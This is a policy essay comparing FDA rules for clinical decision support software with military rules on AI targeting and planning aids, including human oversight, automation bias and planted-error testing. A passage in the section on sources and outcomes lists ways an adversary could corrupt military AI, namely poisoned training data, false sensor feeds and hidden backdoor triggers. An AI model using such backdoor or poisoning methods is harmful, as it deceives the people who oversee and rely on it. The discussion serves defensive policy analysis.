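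The Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the release of the findings in July.

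Nobody outside the investigation appears to know what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens. The display might have shown the date of the satellite image, or a confidence level, or neither. If press accounts of the outdated data are right, the case resembles the hypothetical one of the antibiotic and the missing hospital stay. A program that listed five nominated targets from the same old data would still have included the school. A prominent date on the image, or a check against a current map of schools, would have been more likely to stop the strike.

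### Which rules apply to software that advises?

The table covers the main American rules and proposals, along with British, NATO and international principles.

| Rule | Covers software that only advises? | Names automation bias? | Regulates how options appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | No | No, but it sets general requirements for interfaces |
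| Legal review of weapons | Disputed | No | No |
| Operational testing law | Sometimes | No | No |
| US national security AI policy (2026) | Yes | No | No |
| House committee bill for 2027 | Yes, if enacted | Not in the published wording | Not in the published wording |
| British AI principles (2022) | Yes | No | No |
| NATO AI principles (2021) | Yes | No | No |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes | Yes | No |

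The main American document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected.

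The directive covers some weapons that advise an operator, because its semi-autonomous category includes those that cue the operator to possible targets or rank the targets the operator has selected. Patriot in semi-automatic mode is an example. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. As written, this exclusion leaves out a planning program that runs on a headquarters computer and does not launch weapons. A general may approve a strike because of such a program even if it never went through the directive's review.

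The Department of Defense directive requires the weapons it covers to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status, and that gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off. None of these requirements concerns how many options the interface presents. The directive lists human error and breakdowns in human-machine interaction among the causes of failure that designers should minimize, but it does not use the term "automation bias".

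The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires less review for some urgent uses. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The FDA, by contrast, continues to regulate time-critical software.

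A Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's wording is looser, since "appropriate" human judgment can come well before the weapon selects a target. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. Assigning responsibility this way does not help an officer spot a bad recommendation.

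### Legal review and testing

Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review new weapons for consistency with the law of war before the department buys them. They mainly ask whether the weapon is a prohibited type, causes unnecessary suffering, or cannot be aimed at a specific military target. These questions apply poorly to advisory software because it has no destructive effect of its own.

Britain has a broader duty because, unlike the United States, it is a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that some decision support systems should go through this review because they shape how a force attacks. If states accepted her argument, they would review a system's design and expected use before buying it, but the reviewers would detect over-reliance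 only if they had evidence of how officers behave when using the system.

Operational testing is better suited to producing that evidence. US law defines it as a field test of weapons, equipment or munitions under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. Such a test could include planted errors to see whether officers notice them. But the law requires the full process only for major programs, and many software tools reach users by faster routes. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also cut the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

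### National policy and Congress in 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. The new policy applies to AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies, including software that only advises. It orders them to adopt AI faster and to make sure their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct.

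The memorandum calls for a training curriculum and standard testing methods. It does not address over-reliance on recommendations or how software should present them. The testing methods are unpublished, so people outside the government cannot tell whether they cover either topic.

It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. In June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, had asked the Defense Secretary how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision support software. He assumed that advisory software, like an autonomous weapon, can lead to the deaths of American troops, which the Patriot incidents make plausible.

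Recent defense authorization acts, the annual laws that set military policy, have mostly set reporting requirements. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on autonomous weapons, but neither regulates advice to commanders.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The wording covers planning, target development and the choice of weapons, so it would apply to Maven and the tools from the Air Force experiments. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".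 He said planning normally involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved different language on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require covered systems to allow human supervision and intervention, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Such records could eventually show how often officers approve bad recommendations. The FDA has nothing comparable for non-device CDS.

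Neither bill was law in mid-October. The full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

Another approach would be to treat the software itself as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should include programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike. This would close the gap for software that makes the decision, but it would do less about a program that leaves the decision to an officer who accepts every suggestion.

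### British, NATO and international principles

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out five principles for military AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and its Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) turns them into instructions for the teams that buy and build AI. The principles apply to AI across defense, not only to weapons. One requires that the relevant people understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers include ways to make this possible. This is close to what the FDA asks for under Criterion 4. Another principle, on bias, covers biased or harmful results from the system, not automation bias.

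NATO's six principles of 2021 are similar. They call for AI that is understandable and traceable, and that people can disengage if it behaves in unintended ways. They are commitments among allies and leave each member to write its own rules.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and Britain endorsed, is not binding either. It is the only document in the table that mentions automation bias. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and so reduce the risk of that bias. Skitka's experiment with students gives this approach some support, since training reduced over-reliance but did not end it.

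## Would the FDA's test work for military decision aids?

The FDA's test would separate most targeting aids from planning software, but rarely because of the number of options they show. Most aids that help choose or attack targets analyze sensor data or leave little time for review, so they would fail the test even if they showed several options. The number of options would matter mainly for slower planning tools. A bigger obstacle to using the test is that it depends on institutions that armed forces lack or have only in part, such as an outside regulator and licensed users.

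### Translating the four criteria

No government appears to have rewritten the FDA's criteria for military software. The version below was written for this comparison, and others are possible.

Some published work has linked medicine and the military. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility for civilian harm, suggests that armed forces could learn from medicine where AI helps and where it makes outcomes worse. Its example is a model that wrongly learned to predict severe COVID-19 from patients' position during a scan, because those lying down were more likely to be seriously ill. *From Military to Healthcare* (2023) adapts military ethics principles to generative AI in health care. Cummings discussed weapon and medical interfaces together in 2006. None of these works appears to compare the FDA's device criteria with military rules.

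| | Medical software is not a device if it | A military aid would be exempt from special review if it |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns | does not analyze raw sensor data, such as drone video, radar tracks or intercepted signals |
| Criterion 2 | works from medical information that is well understood and accepted | works from military information that is well understood and accepted, such as maps and fuel tables |
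| Criterion 3 | gives a health care professional options, not a directive | gives a commander or trained staff officer options, not a directive |
| Criterion 4 | gives the professional enough time and explanation to review the advice | gives the officer enough time and explanation to review the advice |

Whether software meets Criterion 1 depends on where one program ends and the next begins. The FDA accepts a summary of another program's output as medical information, for example a note that legally marketed detection software marked 12 places on a scan. Similarly, a military planning tool that receives a list of vehicles found in satellite images by a separate program could be exempt, but the detection program could not. This works in medicine because the FDA also regulates the detection software. An army that copied the rule would have to review its detection software as carefully as the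 FDA does, or mistaken detections would enter the exempt tool as facts.

For Criterion 2, the FDA looks to sources such as textbooks, peer-reviewed research and clinical guidelines. The nearest military equivalents are doctrine, terrain maps, weapon range tables and a unit's reports of its own fuel and ammunition. Intelligence about the enemy is harder to categorize. A written report that a battalion is hiding in a village resembles a radiologist's written findings, but the officer who reads it may not be allowed to know where the information came from.

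Many products combine several kinds of data. Palantir's MetaConstellation draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and users can question it in plain English, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The FDA's exclusion applies to each function separately, so a military reviewer using the same test would have to assess each of such a product's functions separately. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. That favors sorting by function over a single rule for all military AI.

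### Five aids put through the test

The table applies the translated criteria to five invented cases. Each aid explains its advice as well as the available time allows.

| Aid | Avoids raw sensor data? | Uses accepted information? | Gives options? | Leaves time to review? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign planning tool that offers three plans over two days | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
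| Supply route planner that recommends one route for tomorrow | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Target nomination from drone images | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Unranked list of weapons for a target that will move in five minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Air defense aid with a ten-second veto | No | No | No | No | No |

The campaign planning tool works from maps, unit reports and written intelligence. It is exempt because it offers three plans. If it offered only one, it would fail Criterion 3 but still meet the other three. A bad campaign plan can lead to thousands of deaths, yet none of the four criteria depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) would instead base extra oversight partly on whether AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force.

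The number of options also determines whether the supply route planner needs review. The planner uses road maps, bridge limits and vehicle weights to pick a route far from the fighting. Under a military version of the FDA's 2026 policy, a reviewer would ask whether only one route is appropriate. If only one bridge can carry the trucks, the single recommendation is justified, and anyone can check it against the bridge's rated load. If three roads are suitable, the planner needs review, even though its worst likely mistake is a late delivery. The developer could avoid that review by having the planner list two slower roads as well.

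Target nomination software fails the FDA's test because it analyzes images. Offering several options would not change the result, since the FDA regulates even a program that produces a ranked list of diagnoses from an image. A military program that labeled an object "probably a rocket launcher, possibly a fuel truck, possibly a bus" would fail for the same reason as one that labeled it only "rocket launcher". The longer label might make an officer look again, but an army would want to test either program before using it to select targets.

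The list of weapons gives facts about each weapon without ranking them, which is the format that does best in experiments on over-reliance. It still fails Criterion 4 because the target will move in five minutes, even if an officer could compare the range and flight time of four missiles in one minute. Failing the test would not give the officer more time, and would be useful only if it led someone to test the software thoroughly before a crew had to rely on it.

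The air defense aid fails every criterion. More fundamentally, it falls outside the FDA's exclusion because software that fires unless a person stops it does more than recommend. Offering the crew three possible identities for an aircraft would not change this.

The number of options therefore decides two of the five cases, and neither of the tools in those two cases picks individual targets. Because the cases are invented, they don't show how common each kind of aid is. But the FDA's main list of regulated devices follows a similar pattern, since no program on it fails Criterion 3 alone.

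One product can also move between categories during a single mission. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical analyst who receives a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software offers several. Then the target prepares to move, so the analyst asks again, limiting the request to forces already in the area. The software returns one revised course of action and warns that the available weapon has a larger blast radius.

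By this point the analyst has a single recommendation and little time. If only one weapon is within reach, the warning about the blast is much more useful than a second option added only to make a list. A reviewer who classified the product by its first screen would miss its most dangerous use. The FDA considers a maker's intended uses, so a military reviewer following its approach would ask the developer to list the urgent uses too.

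### How a list becomes one recommendation

The FDA's rule concerns what software shows its user. That is usually enough in medicine, because the physician who sees the list of options also writes the prescription. It may not be enough in a military headquarters, where the user and the decision-maker can be different people.

Suppose a program shows an analyst five possible missile launch sites, and the analyst forwards the first one on the list. Another program shows a targeting officer three weapons that could hit that site, and the officer chooses one. The commander then receives one site and one weapon to approve or reject. Both programs give their users options, so both could meet Criterion 3, but the commander receives the equivalent of a directive.

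Hospitals have a milder version of this problem. A resident may choose from a program's list and present a single plan to a senior physician. But the senior physician can walk down the hall and examine the patient, while a commander may be hundreds of miles from the target.

The reverse can also happen, when a program gives a staff one plan and the staff adds two of its own before briefing the commander. The program fails Criterion 3, although the commander has three plans to choose from. The software may therefore show either more or fewer options than the commander receives.

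A chain of command also adds people who might notice a mistake. How much they help depends on whether they check the evidence or just the previous person's conclusion. Suppose an analyst and then two other people review each target the software nominates. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong targets, 12.5% get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the analyst catches half, but the two later reviewers trust the analyst and each catch only 10% of the wrong targets that reach them, about 40% get through (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9).

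Cummings gives a reason to worry about the second outcome. Research on groups shows that people feel less responsible for a task they share, and she thought people would likely treat a computer interface as another group member and shift responsibility to it. She suggested involving as few people as possible in decisions made with such a system. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, by contrast, saw the many experts who check one another during planning as a safeguard. Both could be right, since extra reviewers help if they see the underlying evidence but may do harm if their presence only makes everyone feel that someone else has checked.

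Cummings also describes a flight simulation experiment from 2000 in which participants had to justify their strategies and results. They made fewer errors of omission and commission, and performed better overall. An army could apply this by making the analyst record why the other four launch sites were less likely and send those reasons with the recommendation, so that the commander could question them. But analysts who write dozens of such notes a day might start copying earlier ones.

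### The Army app that went through the FDA

Military decision aids for medical use already fall under the FDA's rule. One example is APPRAISE-HRI, an Android app the US Army developed to help medics identify casualties at risk of severe bleeding. It reads heart rate and blood pressure from a portable monitor and places the casualty in one of three risk levels every minute.

The FDA cleared the app on 5 April 2024 as a Class II device through the 510(k) route, according to the clearance letter and summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical software firm. It was the first AI-enabled software from the Defense Department that the FDA had cleared, according to the U.S. Army's *VITAL SIGNS*.

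The Army states that the app is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment", which resembles the FDA's wording for Criterion 3, but the app is still a device. The clearance documents do not go through the four criteria, but the reason is fairly clear. The app analyzes repeated readings from a monitor, which the FDA treats as a pattern under Criterion 1, and a medic who must decide whom to evacuate first has little time for the review that Criterion 4 requires. Most targeting aids would also fail the test because they rely on sensor data and are used under time pressure.

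Because the app was a device, it had to meet FDA requirements. The FDA (2022) had already placed this type of device in Class II. Its rules for this type require developers to validate the algorithm on an independent data set, use data that represent the intended patients and conditions, and show that they have reduced the risk of users misreading the display. The Army tested the app on 5,895 trauma patients from eight transport sites and one emergency department.

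The table gives the main results. A likelihood ratio of 6.88 means that patients with a hemorrhage were 6.88 times as likely as other patients to be placed at that level. The last column is calculated for an imagined group of casualties, 10% of whom have a hemorrhage.

| Risk level | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a casualty at this level has a hemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 0.18 | 2% |
| II (average) | 0.70 | 7% |
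| III (high) | 6.88 | 43% |

In this group, more than half of the casualties at Level III, the highest level, would not have a hemorrhage. A medic who knows this can treat Level III as a reason to examine someone first, without taking it as proof of a hemorrhage. Officers who use targeting software need the same kind of figure, measured on thousands of cases with known answers.

There is less evidence on how people use the app. In a usability study, Army medics said the app made it easy to determine a patient's risk, and they interpreted its output correctly. The summary does not mention testing whether they noticed when the app was wrong. The validation data came from adults as old as 90, which means many of the patients were not soldiers, and their injuries may differ from battlefield injuries.

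The FDA's review doesn't seem to have delayed the hemorrhage triage software much. Lagasse (2024), in *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*, quotes an Army official who said the process stayed within the FDA's standard deadlines. The whole project took more than two decades, largely because the team had to run clinical studies to collect enough good data. If a military reviewer demanded similar evidence, developers would face the same problem even if the review itself were quick.

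### What the medical rule depends on

APPRAISE-HRI had an outside reviewer, known medical outcomes and a requirement to report harm. Non-device CDS is subject to neither FDA review nor a duty to report harm, but its users are still licensed clinicians who treat identifiable patients and can be sued or lose their licenses. Few of these conditions exist in military targeting and planning.

| Condition | In medicine | In armed forces |
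|---|---|---|
| Outside regulator | The FDA is separate from makers and hospitals | The buyer often reviews its own system |
| Responsible user | A licensed clinician treats one patient | Several officers share a decision that may affect many people |
| Accepted sources | Studies and guidelines that others can check | Secret intelligence that an enemy may have corrupted |
| Observable outcomes | Records often show what happened to the patient | Results may be secret, unclear or never investigated |
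| Harm reporting | Required for devices, but not for non-device CDS | No general public system for decision aids |
| Liability | Patients can sue clinicians, hospitals and sometimes makers | The law shields the government, and often contractors, from many claims |

#### An outside regulator

Jeremiah Kelly, a lawyer who used to head FDA regulatory law for the Army's medical research command, describes the FDA as an independent evaluator of military medical products. The armed forces accepted this role gradually. According to Kelly's *Enhanced Engagement* (2023), a 1964 agreement let the military's own review boards and surgeons general approve secret drug studies without formally filing with the FDA. A 1987 agreement, which also covered medical devices, committed the military to the FDA's ordinary testing rules, and FDA staff with security clearances would review applications for secret studies.

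Secrecy therefore doesn't rule out outside review. A stronger objection is that review causes delay. In 2017, Congress gave the Defense Secretary power to authorize emergency use of unapproved medical products abroad. The Pentagon wanted faster access to freeze-dried plasma, a blood product that other countries already used and soldiers can carry without a freezer. Two senior lawmakers wrote that "waiting a decade" for treatments that could save lives was unacceptable, Fierce Biotech reported.

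*Public Law 115-92* (2018), an article from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), explains that a second law repealed the Pentagon's new power the same day it was granted. The FDA kept the exclusive right to authorize emergency use, and in return the military got wider grounds for requesting it and a faster approval route. The second law, U.S. Congress' *115th Congress Public Law 92*, lists ways to speed up work on military priorities, such as the FDA's existing programs for expedited review. Congress chose to deal with the delay by making the outside agency faster rather than by letting the military approve its own products.

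No agency comparable to the FDA exists for targeting or planning software. The lawyers who review new weapons and the office that oversees operational tests both belong to the department that buys the systems. They can still be rigorous, but they answer to the same Defense Secretary as the commands that want the software quickly.

#### A responsible user

The FDA's definition of a health care professional requires a license, registration or certification from a state or another governing body. A physician who relies carelessly on software can therefore lose the right to practice even if the hospital is satisfied. An officer's qualifications, by contrast, usually come from the same organization that sets the mission and the pace of work.

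The physician also treats one patient at a time, and both want the treatment to work. A targeting officer may approve dozens of nominations in an hour. A mistake may harm allied pilots or civilians in another country, and targeting officers have no licensing board to hear their complaints.

Fear of lawsuits gives clinicians and hospitals another reason to check advice. But US law largely bars service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service, and the government keeps its immunity from claims arising from combat. Contractors often have a defense against lawsuits if they built what the government specified. Commanders can face discipline or criminal charges, but it is hard to prove that an officer was at fault for accepting a recommendation from an aid that the army had trained its staff to use.

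#### Sources and outcomes

An enemy might study a military decision aid and change its behavior to fool it. A patient may lie to clinical software to get opioids, but a disease does not change its symptoms to deceive the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways an enemy could fool a model, including corrupting its training data, feeding it false sensor readings, and tampering with it so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears.

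Explanations can also make deception more effective. Suppose an enemy puts an inflatable missile launcher in a field, sends fake radio messages about it and posts about it on social media. The software reports that three independent sources agree. An officer who reviews the basis of the recommendation, as Criterion 4 intends, may become more confident in it. The data warnings the FDA recommends would not help, because the software has not detected the deception.

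Doctrine isn't a full substitute for clinical guidelines either. Guidelines can rest on trials with thousands of patients, but no army can run randomized trials of war plans against a real enemy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that software trained to follow doctrine may perform poorly against an adversary that uses irregular tactics.

Armed forces also have more trouble finding out whether advice was right. To validate APPRAISE-HRI, the Army could use transfusion records and documented injuries to confirm which patients had bled. After an air strike, drone video can show that a building is gone but not who was inside. The unit may record the strike as a success, and the developer may then train the next version of the software on that record. In medicine, nobody knows how one patient would have fared on another drug either, but researchers can compare many similar patients.

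#### Reporting harm

The military's experience with the FDA also shows that a reporting duty can fail in war. During the 1991 Gulf War, troops took the drug pyridostigmine bromide to protect them against nerve gas. The FDA had allowed the military to give it without informed consent, under certain conditions. In 1997 a senior FDA official, Michael Friedman, wrote to the Pentagon that it had not adequately collected reports of serious side effects. Kelly reports that in the same letter Friedman described similar failures in the use of an experimental vaccine in Bosnia.

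Friedman suspected that part of the cause was that one command made the promises to the FDA and other commands had to carry them out in the field. The same thing could easily happen with decision aids. A procurement office might promise that every wrong nomination will be recorded, but a unit under fire has no time to do so.

Software can record its recommendations and the user's responses automatically, so collecting these records is easier than collecting reports of side effects from soldiers. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would require such records for the systems it covers. A log can show that an officer approved a target in 20 seconds, but someone still has to investigate whether the target was correct.

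### What armed forces can do that the FDA cannot

Armed forces also have advantages over a medical regulator. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to users, technical design and organizations. The FDA has little control over these three factors for non-device CDS, apart from the features a maker adopts to stay exempt. An army can influence all three because it specifies the software, trains the users and decides how they work together.

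An army can write requirements into the purchase contract, such as requiring the software to show the date of every satellite image or to let the commander see the options that the staff rejected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose acquisition standards that include a readable and faithful record of the software's reasoning. Developers may struggle to make such a record faithful, but a date stamp is easy to verify.

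Armed forces can also use exercises to deal with the problem of unclear outcomes. Organizers can plant errors, such as a school marked as a command post, so that they know the right answer in advance. Few hospitals test their physicians this way. Suppose 20 officers each face five planted errors and together catch 70 of the 100. The army can then estimate that similar officers catch roughly 60% to 80% of such errors under those conditions. It could repeat the exercise with another display or under more time pressure.

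This would also fill a gap in the research. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares automation bias at the US Military Academy with that in the general public, describes the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. A 2026 defense law provision calls for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, which may help with testing the software itself. But a model that scores well on its own can still mislead an officer who has 45 seconds per target, so the tests need to include people.

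Legal review before a purchase could add another check, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want legal review to be mandatory for decision support software. Lawyers could use results from exercises to judge whether officers have enough time to verify that a target is military and whether the software's estimates of civilian harm are sound.

These measures could replace some of the medical safeguards, and planted errors might protect people better than Criterion 4 does. Planted errors are weakest against mistakes nobody thought to plant, including new forms of enemy deception. The measures also don't specify who runs the test. A command eager to field a system has a reason to plant easy errors, and outsiders will not know that it did if the results are secret.

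## What could a military rule grade besides the number of options?

A military rule could grade how much harm a wrong recommendation would do, how strongly the software pushes its user toward an action, what the people overseeing it can do, or how often users catch its mistakes. Only the last measure tests directly for over-reliance, but it takes time and many officers. The other three could help a force decide which programs to test.

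In a hypothetical case, a program searches drone video for rocket launchers and shows a targeting officer three vehicles, ranked by its confidence in each. The officer has about five minutes to choose one for attack. The vehicle ranked first is a civilian truck carrying pipes. A rule that only counted options would pass this display but fail it if the developer deleted the second and third vehicles, even though the truck comes first on the screen either way.

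### The seriousness of the situation

The 2014 framework of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which the FDA used in its 2019 draft, grades software by how serious the patient's situation is and what role the output plays. The highest-risk grade is Category IV.

| Patient's situation | Informs clinical management | Drives clinical management | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
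| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. Software is classed as informing if nobody will act on its output immediately or soon, as driving if it guides the next test or treatment, and as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output soon.

A military version would grade the danger to life instead of the patient's situation. The launcher program belongs in the top row, and probably in Category IV because the officer will act within minutes. Listing one vehicle instead of three would not change that.

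The framework also reverses two results from the FDA's test. The planner that recommends one supply route falls in a low category, while the campaign planning tool falls in the top row even though it offers three plans.

The weak point of this scheme is that a developer can get a lower category by redescribing the role of the output. The developer of the launcher program could say that it only drives the decision, because the officer still chooses, and so belongs in Category III. Or the developer could call the display "situational awareness," say that it only informs the decision, and claim Category II. Some commenters on the FDA's 2019 draft could not tell informing from driving, and the agency dropped the categories. A reviewer could resist relabeling by grading the program on how units use it, but would have to visit those units to find out.

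Armed forces would also have to decide whose danger to count. In medicine, the same patient suffers whether the software misses a disease or recommends the wrong treatment. In targeting, missing a real launcher endangers friendly troops, while attacking a truck mistaken for one kills the driver. A force that counted only the danger to its own troops could grade the program as low-risk on a quiet front. Grading by the greater of the two dangers would be safer.

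In medicine, national regulators apply the framework and decide what each category requires of developers. In an armed force, the office that buys the software could grade it, but that office would have an interest in a low grade.

### How strongly the output directs the user

In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks for views on a different grid. Its two axes are how independently a device acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis has four steps, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The military examples in this table are invented.

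| Step | Military example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | A map of all vehicles in an area |
| Action-directing information | A top-ranked target with a weapon in range |
| Action under human supervision | An air defense system that fires unless the crew stops it |
| Fully autonomous action | A drone that attacks what it finds with nobody watching |

The FDA's examples show why the grid needs its second axis. Among outputs that only provide information, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high. Among devices that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

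Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. An output is more directive when it is more precise, more personal, or clearer about the next step, whether or not it uses words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Grading directiveness fits the experiments better than counting options does, because the largest difference in the battlefield simulation was between plain information and any kind of recommendation.

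Suppose the first line of the launcher display reads "Launcher, 94% confidence, artillery in range, likely to move in six minutes." The line is specific and points toward an attack, even though it contains no instruction. A reviewer would probably rate it as action-directing and rate the possible harm as severe. Listing two more vehicles below it would make little difference to either rating. If the developer removed the ranking and showed three video stills with their locations, the display would be less directive, but an error would be just as deadly.

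The FDA is also considering whether a function becomes riskier when generalists use it instead of specialists, and how to treat a conversation that starts with information and ends with instructions (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). Both questions matter for armed forces. An officer not trained in imagery analysis would have trouble recognizing a pipe truck, and an analyst can start with a ranked list of targets and, a few questions later, receive a single course of action.

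The grid could not replace Criterion 3, because it does not determine which software is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes this and adds that the FDA has not said what evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The agency describes its discussion paper as a basis for discussion that changes no policy. A defense ministry that copied the grid would have to decide for itself which software to review, for example every program whose errors could kill someone.

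#### What the commenters disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is over where to set the boundaries between categories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the idea of two axes but argues that neither manufacturers nor reviewers can place a device on them consistently, so it wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that if a small difference in description brings a much heavier burden, manufacturers may "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". A rule that counts options gives manufacturers the same incentive.

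The FDA is considering treating software as riskier if patients use it, because it believes patients are less able to judge an output. The Chamber also opposes this, arguing that the risk depends on the safeguards between the output and the action. By that reasoning, the launcher program would be safer if a second officer had to inspect the video before an attack, regardless of how the screen looked.

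The FDA and the Chamber also disagree about testing. The FDA would evaluate devices somewhat as medicine evaluates physicians, using standardized tests of competence and then confirming the results in realistic settings. The Chamber prefers to test devices on the specific tasks they will perform, because it does not want a good score to imply general competence. Testing specific tasks seems better for targeting, since a program that answers questions about doctrine well may still misidentify trucks.

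The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favors this tradeoff because it would lower costs before a product earns anything. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA asked separately how to monitor AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements. The tradeoff looks worse for armed forces than for hospitals, because a force often can't find out whom it hit and so may not learn that a recommendation was wrong.

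Views also differ on who is to blame. Healthcare Dive's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports the position of health care providers. The Pentagon takes nearly the opposite position and holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, so a military developer has less reason to place its own program high on the grid.

A developer could evade the grid by adding an approval button. On paper, this turns autonomous action into supervised action, even if officers approve every action. Whoever places a program on the grid would therefore need to be independent of the developer and to watch people using it.

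### Duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 14, a developer must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its capabilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
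- stop it

The Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so Article 14 could serve only as a template. If a company sold the same image recognition software to a civilian police force, the exclusion would not cover the police version.

Article 14 does not mention the number of options. It would be useful for the launcher program because it would draw attention to the officer's working conditions. If the officer cannot open the video, or a commander expects an attack every five minutes, the officer has no real power to reject the truck, even with two other vehicles on the screen. An officer who sees only one vehicle but has clear images, time and the authority to say no exercises better oversight.

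The duty on automation bias is weak because it only requires developers to enable people to remain aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. Awareness alone also has a limited effect, as Skitka's experiment with students showed. An army could comply with such a duty by showing officers one slide about the bias and giving them a reject button, even if they never used it.

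The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from surveillance cameras. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Under a similar rule for the launcher program, two officers would examine the video without conferring.

In a military version, the developer would have to build the controls, the unit would have to assign trained people with enough authority, and an outside body would have to check both. National authorities do that checking in the EU, but armed forces generally have no equivalent.

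In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people often cannot do what the policies expect. He proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that human oversight works before adopting an algorithm. For military decision aids, the most direct evidence would come from planting errors.

### How often users catch planted errors

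The basic measure is simple. If *c* is the catch rate,

*c* = planted errors that users reject ÷ planted errors that users see.

In an exercise, organizers would put the pipe truck at the top of the list and record whether the officer rejects it. If officers reject 70 of 100 such errors, *c* is 70%.

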